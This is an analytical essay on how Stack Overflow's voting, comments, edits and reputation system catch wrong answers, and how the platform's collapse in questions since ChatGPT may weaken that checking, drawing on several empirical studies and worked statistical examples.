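# AI answers and the decline of peer correction in technical communities

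## How peers correct answers on a technical question site

In peer correction, members of a community catch and fix each other's wrong advice by voting, commenting, editing, reviewing or posting a better answer. Programmers have relied on it for years. A developer who gets an unfamiliar error message searches for it, finds a page where someone asked about the same error long ago, and copies the code from the answer with the most votes. Thousands of people may have already read that answer, and many of them could have objected if it was wrong, which makes copying it less risky.

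The best-known site where peers correct technical answers is Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008. It is the programming site of Stack Exchange, a network of question sites, where users publicly post questions and others answer them. In *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted 14.5 million questions, 22.7 million answers and 7.6 million registered users on the site in August 2017. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, programmers have been able to ask a language model the same questions and read its reply, an AI answer, in private. Fewer of them now post on Stack Overflow, though the number of questions began falling before ChatGPT's release. The worry is that the people who used to check strangers' answers are leaving while machine-written advice and code increase. How much that matters depends on how this checking worked, and how well it worked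 before language models.

### One wrong answer, check by check

An Android programmer might ask why an app fails to connect to a server and throws an SSL exception. SSL and its successor TLS are protocols that encrypt a connection and let the app use a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Someone might reply with a dozen lines of Java that make the app trust every certificate. This stops the exception but also removes the protection, because an attacker who intercepts the connection can now present any certificate. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) found 32 near-copies of this kind of code in Stack Overflow answers, the largest cluster of insecure code in their data.

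The simplest way to correct a bad answer is to post a better one below the same question, which anyone who knows better can do. Sometimes this works. In one thread that Fischer and colleagues describe, an answer from 2011 recommended DES, an encryption method too weak to use. Commenters pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013. The proper solution to the certificate problem takes more code and more understanding, so readers in a hurry are less likely to choose it.

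Readers choose between competing answers by voting each one up or down, and an answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. But people tend to upvote whatever made their error go away, and the trust-everything code does that. The person who asked can also mark one answer as having solved the problem. Acceptance has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it relies on the judgement of one person who did not know the solution. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 copies.

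Comments, the short notes beneath an answer, are the best check for this error because one sentence ("this disables certificate checking") is enough to flag it. Of the 32 copies, six had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and a seventh had a warning in the answer itself against use in production. The other 25 had no warning. Readers may miss even a good comment, because the site shows only five under an answer by default and puts the rest behind a link. In *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted 4.4 million comments hidden this way in September 2017.

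An edit changes the answer itself. The site keeps every earlier version, so an author who dislikes a change can reverse it. Experienced members edit directly, while everyone else submits suggestions that reviewers approve or reject. Under the site's guidance, members should edit an answer rather than suggest corrections in comments, but Zhang and colleagues show a case in which two reviewers rejected a suggested edit and told its author to write a comment or an answer.

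The remaining tools, closing and deletion, do little about wrong answers. Members close questions, traditionally for reasons such as having no single right answer, and closing blocks new answers but leaves existing ones in place. If our certificate question closed early, the bad answer would stay and nobody could post a better one. The rule about single right answers has softened, and on 19 February 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) opened its trial of opinion-based questions to all users. Stack Overflow's *trusted user* help page lets the most senior members vote to delete an answer with a score of −1 or lower. The matching page elsewhere in the network gives two grounds for such a vote: the answer is of extremely low quality, or it does not attempt to answer the question. It does not list being wrong as a ground. Peer correction on Stack Overflow therefore works mostly by adding material and reordering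 it, and a confident, well-formatted, mistaken answer with a positive score can stay up indefinitely.

### Reputation, and who may do what

A member's power to correct others depends on reputation points, which come mainly from other users' votes. New members start with 1 point. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. An upvote on a question earned 5 until November 2019, when Stack Overflow raised it to 10 and recalculated everyone's total (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*, 2019). The thresholds below applied for most of the site's life.

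| Reputation | What the member may do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Upvote |
| 50 | Comment on any post |
| 125 | Downvote |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen a question |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete an answer with a score of −1 or lower |

The thresholds keep spammers and cranks from voting and commenting. They also exclude many people with useful evidence, such as a newcomer who copies some code, finds that it fails and can't downvote it or comment on it. The company has come to a similar view. It gave new users "free votes" to cast before they qualify (Stack Overflow, 2025), and its list of the previous year's changes includes wider access to voting and comments (Stack Overflow, 2026).

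Comments earn no reputation, so the system rewards new answers but barely rewards the upkeep of old ones. Fischer and colleagues found a member with 17,700 points, in the top 2% of the site, who had posted nine insecure snippets across various questions. They saw no sign of bad intent. The member was an Android expert who apparently did not know about the vulnerability, and readers could not tell this from the points, which had been earned for other knowledge.

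### How well it worked before AI

Fischer and colleagues tested whether votes reflected the security of answers. They collected 1,429 answers containing Java security code that recurred in similar form elsewhere on the site, and labelled each answer by hand against a fixed list of unsafe practices. They judged 644 insecure, or 45%. The insecure answers had a higher mean score than the secure ones (14 against 5), but a few very popular insecure answers could produce that gap, and the team's statistical test found no reliable difference in scores (p = 0.97). Readers therefore could not use the score to judge whether an answer was secure. Acceptance was no better a guide, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers were insecure, again 45%. Members with at least 20,000 points did somewhat better, with 71 insecure answers out of 208, or 34%.

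Security is close to a worst case for peer correction, though, because insecure code still runs. A reader who tries it gets what they wanted and has no reason to come back and complain, as they would if the code crashed. The labels were also somewhat hard on old answers, because the team judged posts going back to 2008 by the standards of its own day, and some of those posts used methods that researchers broke only later.

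Outdated advice makes a fairer test, since users often discover the problem when the advice fails. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) started with 52,177 answers under which a commenter had used a word such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". In 58.4% of them, the comment arrived within 24 hours of the answer, from which the team inferred that the answer was probably out of date when it was posted. That percentage covers all the keyword matches, and hand-checking suggested that about a quarter of them were false alarms. The finding is usually taken as a criticism of answerers, but it also shows that in these cases someone noticed the problem within a day.

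The team examined 669 confirmed cases of obsolete answers by hand. Members updated the obsolete answer in 20.5% of them and added a new answer in 6.3%, and these reactions took 118 days on average. The team found no askers who had moved the acceptance mark to a better answer. Because somebody had already noticed the problem in all of these cases, the team also searched for answers citing RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. They found 10,793 answers citing a document that a newer one had since replaced, and members had updated 611 of them, or 5.7%. Some of the rest may still be good advice, since an old standard can be cited for a point that never changed, but the share updated is very low.

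Readers who also read the comments were better off than these numbers suggest. In 44.8% of the hand-checked cases, the complaining comment included an updated solution, so the correction was on the page even if nobody had moved it into the answer. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues' study of comments, an accepted answer from July 2010 had a score of 376, while a March 2013 comment pointing out its flaw had 1,135 upvotes. Voters had evidently recognized the flaw, but the warning was in a comment rather than in the answer.

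Published figures on how often comments lead to edits seem to disagree wildly, mainly because they are shares of different things. For the study of comments, the team labelled a random sample of 3,000 and found that 17.3% pointed out a weakness in the answer. Of the 11.4 million answers with comments, at most 14.1% had an edit after a comment. Many of the rest needed no edit, because a large share of comments say thank you or add a link. Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, narrowed the question to comments that report a problem or ask for more detail. They read 1,221 comments on 384 answers, and about half were of this kind. Members dealt with 55.3% of those requests within 24 hours, but 36.5% were still open after a year. Upvotes did not help distinguish these requests, which scored no differently from other comments.

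The lowest figure in circulation for how often comments lead to edits comes from a 2019 study by Soni and Nadi, but later papers report it differently. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) gives it as about 5% of comments leading to an edit. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that someone edited 4.6% of answers after a comment, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.1% above. Software that matches comments to edits is also error-prone. When Mai and colleagues tested one such method, from a later study by Tang and Nadi, it found only 12.6% of the genuine pairs. Sheikhaei and colleagues' hand count of year-old requests is a better measure of neglect.

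Edits are common and mostly small. In the *SOTorrent* (2018) dataset, which records every version of every post, 36.1% of questions and answers had at least one edit, and 44.1% of edits changed a single line. In *An empirical study of Java code improvements based on Stack Overflow answer edits*, Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) found a lower share among accepted answers about Java, with edits in 16.11% of the 874,438 they studied. They offered 80 of these improvements to open-source projects with code similar to the version before the edit, and the maintainers accepted 19.

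Peer edits do not always improve an answer. Wiratsin and colleagues summarise an analysis by Mondal and others of 94,994 edited Python answers, which found that editing brought the answer closer to the question in 53.3% of cases and introduced a new security vulnerability in 20.5%. Another study they review found that members never corrected most of the vulnerable C and C++ snippets on the site. Slow correction also does harm, because people keep copying the faulty code in the meantime. Mai and colleagues describe an Amazon messaging snippet with a bug that could send a program into an infinite loop. The snippet was up for about eleven months and received thousands of visits before a commenter caught the bug.

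So the peer correction that AI might be weakening caught some errors quickly but fixed them slowly and inconsistently, and it almost never caught errors that weren't obvious. None of these studies compares the site with a version of itself that had no checking, though that comparison would be the most useful.

### Why the number of readers matters

A little arithmetic shows what a community stands to lose when readers leave. The following is an illustration, with an invented probability. Suppose each competent reader of a wrong answer has probability p of flagging the error. The chance that one reader misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n readers all miss it is

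(1 − p)^n

Many readers together can catch most errors even if each reader catches few. If each reader catches only one error in twenty (p = 0.05), a group of 60 readers misses a given error about 5% of the time, while a group of 6 misses it 74% of the time.

The formula assumes that all readers have the same p, that n counts only competent, attentive readers (far fewer than page views), and that flagging an error is as good as fixing it, which the evidence on obsolete answers contradicts. Most importantly, it assumes that readers judge independently. On Stack Overflow, they see the score and the acceptance mark before they read any code, and a high score may well lead them to dismiss a doubt. They also share gaps in their training.

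The result changes a great deal when readers share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the average p is still 0.05, but nobody in the community can recognise half of all errors, and each reader has a 0.10 chance of catching any error in the other half. An error now gets past 6 readers 77% of the time, much as before, but it gets past 60 readers 50% of the time instead of 5%, because extra readers don't help with errors that nobody can recognise. The certificate code seems to belong to that half. When a community shrinks, the additional errors that get through are therefore mainly ones its members could have recognised.

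### Three ways AI could weaken correction, and how to measure them

One route is private diversion, in which a programmer resolves a question in a private chat with an AI and nothing appears in public for others to check. In the formula, n drops to one because the only reader is the person who needed help. The next programmer with the same problem finds no page about it. However, a wrong answer in a private chat misleads one person, while the threads containing insecure answers in Fischer and colleagues' sample had more than 36,000 views on average.

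Contributor thinning is a fall in the number of people available to answer questions and check posts. Its effect depends on how the volume of posts changes. If questions and checkers both fall by half, each new post could in principle get as much attention as before. But old posts still need upkeep, and they rely heavily on passers-by for it. In Zhang and colleagues' study of obsolete answers, people new to the thread spotted the problem most often (38.2% of cases), compared with 24.3% for the answer's own author. Search engines bring these people to the thread, and programmers who ask a chatbot instead don't see the outdated answer.

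Review overload occurs when more posts arrive than the available people can check, which can happen even if nobody leaves the site. If ten times as many posts compete for the same readers, each post gets a tenth of the attention, so the post in the example would have 6 readers instead of 60. Language models can also help with correction. Mai and colleagues trained one to turn neglected comments into edits and submitted 50 of these edits to Stack Overflow, where the site's reviewers accepted 21.

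Researchers rely mainly on two designs to separate these effects from everything else that has happened to programming since 2022. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that was not exposed to the event. In an invented example, weekly questions fall from 100 to 60 on one site after a chatbot appears, and from 100 to 90 on a similar site whose users cannot get the chatbot. The second site's drop of 10 is an estimate of what would have happened on the first site anyway, so the chatbot's estimated effect is the remaining drop of 30. The estimate is reliable only if the two sites would otherwise have moved in parallel. If the chatbot also drew users away from the comparison site, the estimate is too small.

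An interrupted time series estimates an event's effect without a second group, by extending the trend from before the event and comparing it with what followed. If a site had 100 questions a week when a chatbot launched, and that number had been falling by 2 each month, the trend predicts 76 a week after a year. If the site actually has 50, the estimated effect is a loss of 26 questions a week. The method cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month. The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend the analyst assumes. If the decline was already speeding up, the site would have fallen below 76 without the chatbot, and a straight line would overstate the chatbot's effect. For a site that was shrinking before ChatGPT existed, the choice of trend can change the estimate considerably.

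## Stack Overflow's fall in questions, 2014 to 2026

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014. By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the monthly number of new questions had fallen by nearly half, and it has since fallen by another 99%. The usual source for these numbers is the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool that lets anyone run queries on the network's database of posts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* ("Stack Overflow under 1,000 questions a month"), reported these counts from data up to 24 October 2026:

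| Month | New questions | Share of the March 2014 figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 0.8% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

The same data contained 808 questions for the first 24 days of October, or about 34 a day, compared with 32 a day in September and 33 in August, so the fall may have levelled off at around 1,000 questions a month. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, programmers asked about as many questions in the first seven months of 2026 as in two days of 2016.

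### Why published counts differ

The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total shrinks as people delete posts. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) took its total from a query run at the start of August 2026. In mid-August Huxiu reported 1,304 questions for the same month, and by October the count was 1,175. Nearly a fifth of July's questions had apparently disappeared in under three months. The totals for old months barely change. For March 2014, PPC Land had 207,204 questions, and the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* (2026) had 207,189 from the site's official API.

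PPC Land points out that deletion makes the fall since 2014 look smaller than it was, because people have had twelve years to delete questions from that year. Over a few months, deletion makes the newest figures, including those for October 2026, look better than they are.

Deletion can't explain every discrepancy. PPC Land counted 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 3,314 for December 2025, and both numbers were higher in the October data. One set of figures probably contains an error or comes from a slightly different query. PPC Land also reported that questions rose by 34% from June to July, while the October data showed a 31% fall. These discrepancies are small compared with the fall from 207,000, but they make the figure for any single month of 2026 unreliable.

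The worst mistakes come from treating a partial month as a full one. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the monthly volume at "about 300". PPC Land later counted 2,910 questions for the whole of January, or 94 a day. Three days at that rate comes to about 280, so the 300 almost certainly covered only the first few days of January.

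### The decline before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (May 2025) dates the start of the decline to around 2014, the year of the site's best single month. PPC Land's yearly totals show a milder early decline. The site received more than two million questions every year from 2013 to 2017, with a peak of 2,183,926 in 2016. The total fell to 1.76 million in 2019, rose to 1.86 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and then fell to 1.34 million in 2022. That was 39% below the 2016 peak, and most of the loss came after 2020. The yearly total then fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

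The most common explanation for the early decline is that the site treated newcomers badly. Members closed questions quickly, often as duplicates of older ones, and were sometimes curt. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% met an obstacle. Huxiu says members closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. If this is the same research, Huxiu has overstated it, because the obstacles also included getting no reply.

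Programmers also had other places to get help. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes developers moving to Discord and Telegram groups from around 2020, where asking questions was more relaxed, and others turning to video. It also attributes the decline to the company no longer improving the product. Some decline was probably inevitable because the site discourages duplicates, and most basic questions about an established language need to be asked only once.

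All of this fits a slow decline but fits the period after 2022 badly, because the site had been turning beginners away for years and still received 1.3 million questions in 2022. The site's reputation may still explain why people left so quickly once they had an alternative. A programmer who expected strangers to close their question had little reason to stay when a chatbot would answer it in seconds. We therefore can't divide the decline into a part caused by moderation and a part caused by AI, since a friendlier site would presumably have lost fewer people to the same chatbot.

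### Estimates for the first six months

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) made the most careful attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Their difference-in-differences study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming sites whose users could not officially get ChatGPT, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's SegmentFault. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university-level and research mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams.

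The team counted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. That gave them 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. They fitted this model:

log(posts on site p in week t) = α_p + λ_t + β × Treated_{p,t} + ε_{p,t}

The term α_p accounts for permanent differences in size between the sites, and λ_t accounts for whatever affected all five in a given week, such as a holiday. Treated equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and ε is the error term. The coefficient β is the change on Stack Overflow minus the change on the other sites.

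The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the model is in logarithms, this means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%. That figure is an average over a period in which ChatGPT was still spreading. The team also estimated each week separately and found that the gap widened until it settled at about 25% around the end of April 2023.

Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, an estimate that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Much of the early effect was therefore on answers.

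The overall result held when the team dropped the Russian and Chinese sites, allowed each site its own trend, or started the data in 2019. The team regards 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too. But the estimate could also be too high. With only one affected site, anything else that happened to Stack Overflow alone in those months counts as ChatGPT's effect, including its ban on posting AI answers, which came within a week of the release.

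Burtch and colleagues (2024) found similar results using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected series chosen to track the affected one before the event. They estimated that by late March 2023, ChatGPT had reduced daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12% and weekly questions in its 50 most popular topics by more than 10% per topic. They found no comparable fall in Reddit communities on the same subjects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a larger figure from this work, a drop in posting of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. That figure may refer to a different measure or version of the analysis.

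People still quote falls of 10% and 25% as the size of AI's effect on Stack Overflow, but these figures describe the winter and spring after ChatGPT's release. The number of questions fell much further afterwards.

### How much of the later fall is due to AI

The comparison with other sites can't be extended to 2025 or 2026. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that people in Russia and China soon had capable models of their own and that AI models became much better at mathematics, so those sites no longer show what would have happened without AI.

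The remaining option is to extrapolate from the earlier trend. Between 2016 and 2022 the yearly total fell by an average of about 8% a year, and at that pace the site would have received roughly 1.05 million questions in 2025. Using only the steeper fall from 2020 to 2022, about 15% a year, gives a projection of around 820,000. The actual total for 2025, according to PPC Land, was 108,981, which is 90% below the first projection and 87% below the second, so the choice of trend makes little difference.

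A more formal estimate is somewhat lower. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, ran an interrupted time series analysis on 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. By late November 2025, the number of questions was about 80% below the level projected from the trend in the two years before ChatGPT. Questions were already falling fast in those years, which presumably lowers the projection and so narrows the gap.

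These projections don't identify the cause, but AI is by far the best candidate, given the timing and how quickly programmers adopted it. In Stack Overflow's own surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

Even so, people switching to AI may not account for the whole gap. If the 21% who did not use AI tools in 2025 had kept asking at the rate of the steeper projection, they alone would have posted about 170,000 questions, well above the actual total. This calculation is crude because the people who asked the most questions may also have been the keenest users of AI. But it suggests that some people who were not using AI also stopped asking. One plausible reason is that a site with fewer answerers is less worth asking on. AI would still have started that process, but the lost questions would not necessarily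 return if people stopped using AI.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker still, because Han and colleagues' data end in November 2025. In February 2026, Stack Overflow launched a redesign and began allowing opinion-based questions. In the company's small survey that April, 59% of respondents used AI agents, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. No trend line can separate the effects of changes that happened so close together. It is reasonable to attribute most of the fall since 2022 to AI, directly or indirectly, but nobody has a credible figure for AI's share in 2025 or 2026.

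### Which questions left

Han and colleagues also asked what kind of question disappeared. They sampled 30 questions about the Python language from each day between late November 2020 and late November 2025, 54,600 in all, and sorted them by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, basic questions averaged 33.5% of the total, and three years after its release they made up about 6.7%. Intermediate questions fell from 53.3% to 35.1%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. (The three final shares add up to about 96%, so they are approximate.)

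A language model sorted the questions by difficulty. Four trained people first labelled 324 questions using an existing rubric for the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions, and all four agreed on 124 of them. The team used those 124 to check the model's labels, then had it label the full sample. A second model gave similar results. The low rate of agreement is a reason for caution, though, because the team checked the model only on questions that all four people had labelled the same way.

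The second measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the decision points in a piece of code, such as branches and loops, so it doesn't rely on human judgement. Across 13 languages, the code in questions was about 4.9% more complex than the earlier trend predicted. Both measures suggest that questions became harder, but the change in complexity is small compared with the more than threefold rise in the share of advanced questions, perhaps partly because a hard question can involve very simple code.

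Programmers now post far fewer advanced questions than before, even though such questions make up a larger share of the total. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, or 86%. Basic questions fell from roughly 37,000 to under 300, or 99%.

Han and colleagues report that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing material for a language model to learn from. They compared the most-used fifth of tags (the labels that users attach to questions) with the least-used fifth. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points a week under the popular tags, which was statistically significant, and by 0.11 points a week under the rare tags, which was not.

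Those two numbers are nearly the same. The rare tags made up only about 0.2% of all tag use, so their estimate is noisy, and the fact that one result is statistically significant and the other isn't does not show that the two groups differ. The comparison between languages is better evidence. Languages with more questions before ChatGPT tended to lose questions faster, and the earlier study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the same pattern using the number of GitHub projects in each language. Han and colleagues also checked 2019 to 2022 for a similar shift away from popular topics and found none, which counts against the idea that the site had run out of common questions.

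The basic questions that Stack Overflow lost were the ones the most members could check, so someone who knew better had a good chance of seeing a wrong answer. But language models were also least likely to need correcting on these questions, and the old answers are still available. The advanced questions that remain probably each have fewer readers who can check the answers.

### The company's reply

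Stack Overflow published a reply titled *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated* on 29 October 2026, the day after the low September count reached the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News. The company's senior vice-president of community argues in the reply, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for its disappearance. The reply does not dispute the counts or offer others.

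The reply's main evidence is the company's annual survey, which collected 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026). In the survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. According to the reply, developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to verify AI answers.

The first of these findings agrees with the counts and may understate the change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the company recruited respondents to its 2023 survey largely through its own sites. If it recruited the same way again, people who had stopped using the sites altogether were the least likely to answer.

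The claim about advanced questions is true of their share of all questions, but not of their number. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 had been advanced, that would be 94% fewer than the estimated 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022.

Question counts don't show whether developers visit to verify AI answers, because they don't include page views. The site still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and people may well consult them often. The reply also mentions the company's other business, which includes licensing its content to AI developers, selling an internal knowledge system to companies and running a trial site where agents exchange solutions. These may keep the company healthy, but they do not bring questions back to the public site.

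The argument about verification also weakens as the archive ages. A programmer can check an AI answer about a ten-year-old library against years of answers and comments, but may find nothing to check it against if the library was released in 2026. Stack Overflow now receives about 32 questions a day on all of programming, so new libraries may get little or no discussion there.

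## Who still answers and checks on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow could lose most of its questions and still correct errors as well as before if enough knowledgeable people kept reading what remained. So who left matters more than how many posts were lost. Researchers have used several methods to identify who left, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

### Newcomers or experts?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the fall in posts during ChatGPT's first six months and found similar declines among users at all levels of experience. Burtch and colleagues, using data from October 2021 to March 2023, found the losses mainly among newer users. *Engagement or entanglement*, a study of a leading question site, similarly found that users with less expertise contributed fewer questions and answers.

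*When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), the paper found that high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate as generative AI became widely available. The same article says that less established contributors still tended to leave first, but their departures didn't speed up in the same way. To take invented numbers, suppose 10% of low-reputation users leave every month, while the monthly rate for high-reputation users rises from 2% to 5%. The high-reputation rate has more than doubled, but low-reputation users are still twice as likely to leave.

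In August 2026, Du and colleagues reported that newcomer retention in seven online communities had fallen by nearly half in the areas where AI answers questions best, while the core of established members remained.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because some concern posts and others concern people. Suppose a site has 100 newcomers who each post one answer a month and 10 veterans who each post 40. After a chatbot appears, half the newcomers leave, and every veteran stays but posts half as much. A researcher who counts posts finds a 50% fall in both groups, much as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did. A researcher who counts people finds that half the newcomers left and all the veterans stayed, much as Burtch and Du did. If some veterans lose interest and quit the following year, a researcher who tracks departures finds what Ching found. Veterans account for 200 of the 250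 monthly answers lost before any of them quit.

The studies also define seniority differently. Someone who opened an account in 2010 and has asked three questions since is an old user by account age but a beginner by reputation. Burtch's data end four months after ChatGPT's release and del Rio-Chanona's end after six, which is early for a ten-year veteran to have left. Testing this reconciliation would require following the same people's posts and departures over several years.

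Ching attributes the experts' withdrawal to what he calls signal compression. When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, a good answer no longer shows that its author knows anything, so the people who invested most in their knowledge have the least reason to keep displaying it. This is plausible, but records of who stopped posting don't show why they stopped. Experts may also have run out of interesting questions, disliked the site's policies or found better uses for their time. The article also dates the acceleration inconsistently, placing it "in 2022" in one passage and after 2022 in another. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so any acceleration earlier that year must have had another cause.

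Losing either veterans or newcomers would weaken correction, but a drop in veterans' activity would matter immediately because they can edit without review and vote to delete posts. Newcomers can do less, but they bring fresh attention to old threads, and some would have become veterans. A new member needs 2,000 points to edit freely, or about 200 upvotes on answers if upvotes are the only source of points. That was a reasonable goal when the site received 100,000 questions a month but is much harder at around 1,000, so the site may struggle to replace experienced editors even if AI stops drawing them away.

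### Frequent askers and frequent answerers

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how different kinds of members behaved. The researchers took two years of Stack Overflow data, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, and sorted 926,739 users by what they had posted in the first year. Users with fewer than 10 posts were classed as low-activity. Among the rest, "consumers" were those whose posts were at least 80% questions, "producers" were those whose posts were at least 80% answers, and everyone in between was a hybrid.

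| Group | Users | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity | 883,382 | 95.3% |
| Producers | 20,650 | 2.2% |
| Hybrids | 11,383 | 1.2% |
| Consumers | 11,324 | 1.2% |

The team then ran an interrupted time series analysis on each group's weekly averages. Consumers' questions, which started the period at about 1.64 per user, fell by 0.05 more than the trend predicted when ChatGPT came out, then declined slightly faster than before. Their answers, which started at 1.10 per user, rose by 0.175. Producers' questions did not change significantly. Their answers, which started at 3.76 per user, immediately fell by about 0.22 and then declined faster than before.

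Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers shifted from asking questions to answering them. Their numbers don't support this if it means that consumers as a group gave more answers.

The averages must cover only people who posted something that week. If all 20,650 producers had averaged 3.76 answers a week, they would have posted about 78,000 answers weekly, but the whole dataset averages about 24,000. Members who quit drop out of the calculation, which can raise the average.

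In Kim and colleagues' breakdown, 7,308 consumers had answered at least one question before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 4,506 did not answer again in the following year; they had averaged 1.83 answers each. The 2,802 who continued barely changed, averaging 2.77 answers before the release and 2.75 after. Another 611 answered for the first time, averaging 2.36. By these figures, consumers gave about 16,000 answers in the year before the release and about 9,100 in the year after, a fall of 43%. The average per answerer rose because the people who answered least had left. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these departures contributed to the rise. The 611 new answerers, who may well include people whom AI helped to get started, replaced fewer than one in seven of those who stopped.

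The 43% doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect either. The team selected people who were active in the first year, so some would have become inactive in the second year anyway, and the sample excluded anyone who joined later.

This method of selection creates a subtler problem for the main result. Some users who asked nine questions and gave one answer in the first year ask a lot every year, while others had an unusually question-heavy year and will return to a more even mix. As a group, consumers should therefore ask relatively less and answer relatively more after the selection year, and producers should do the reverse, an effect called regression to the mean. The selection year ended the day before ChatGPT's release, so any such shift would appear at that moment and look like an effect of ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues got similar results with different cut-offs for activity and for the share of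 questions, but changing the cut-offs doesn't remove the problem. A better check would be to sort users by their posts in an earlier year and see whether the same shift appears when no chatbot had come out.

#### Whose answers askers accepted

The findings on acceptance are more convincing because the team didn't choose people by how often askers accepted their answers. At the release, the accepted share of consumers' answers fell by 2 percentage points relative to the earlier trend and continued to decline. The share for producers rose by about 2.3 points and then fell slightly. The gap between the two groups immediately widened by 4.3 points.

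Kim and colleagues checked whether consumers had moved on to harder questions or to ones the asker had abandoned, or faced more competition from other answers. None of these explained the decline. Consumers' answers may instead have become less accurate, or askers may have come to prefer answers from established members. If accuracy fell, askers could still tell some better answers from worse ones, which is good news for peer correction. If askers simply favoured familiar names, the widening gap is little evidence of how well they judge answers. In Fischer and colleagues' study, acceptance did not indicate whether an answer's code was secure.

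#### Were consumers posting ChatGPT's answers?

To find out, the team took 54,575 random questions from the two years and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answer them. They then measured how close each person's answer was to GPT-3.5's, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. When ChatGPT came out, average similarity rose by a statistically significant 0.018 for consumers and barely changed for producers. A second embedding model gave consistent results.

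The rise in average similarity is consistent with some consumers pasting or adapting ChatGPT's answers, but it can't show which answers those were. The average could also have risen because different people were answering or because the questions had changed. One of the closest matches in the data, with a similarity of 0.918, answers a question about finding the most expensive chicken product in a table. The person and ChatGPT both filtered the table to chicken and then picked the row with the highest price, as most competent programmers would.

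On the other hand, the data probably miss the most blatant cases. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) notes that the network's public data leave out deleted answers, and that moderators could delete answers they suspected a model had written. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of data, so the true rise in machine-like answers may have been larger than they found. Producers may also have had more reason to obey the site's ban on AI answers, which complicates both these results and the earlier estimates.

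Long-standing contributors appear to have used AI too, and to account for part of the rise in language-model vocabulary. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* followed 9,573 people across the network who had posted at least three answers in the year before ChatGPT and at least three in the year after. Their use of words typical of language models rose more on sites with a lot of code, by about 60% of the increase seen for those sites as a whole. For this group, the only statistically significant measure was the share of answers containing any such word. Liangfei Qiu, in a summary from the Warrington College of Business, says that AI helped Stack Overflow users write more answers and made those answers more organised and readable, but that people who relied on it too heavily participated less.

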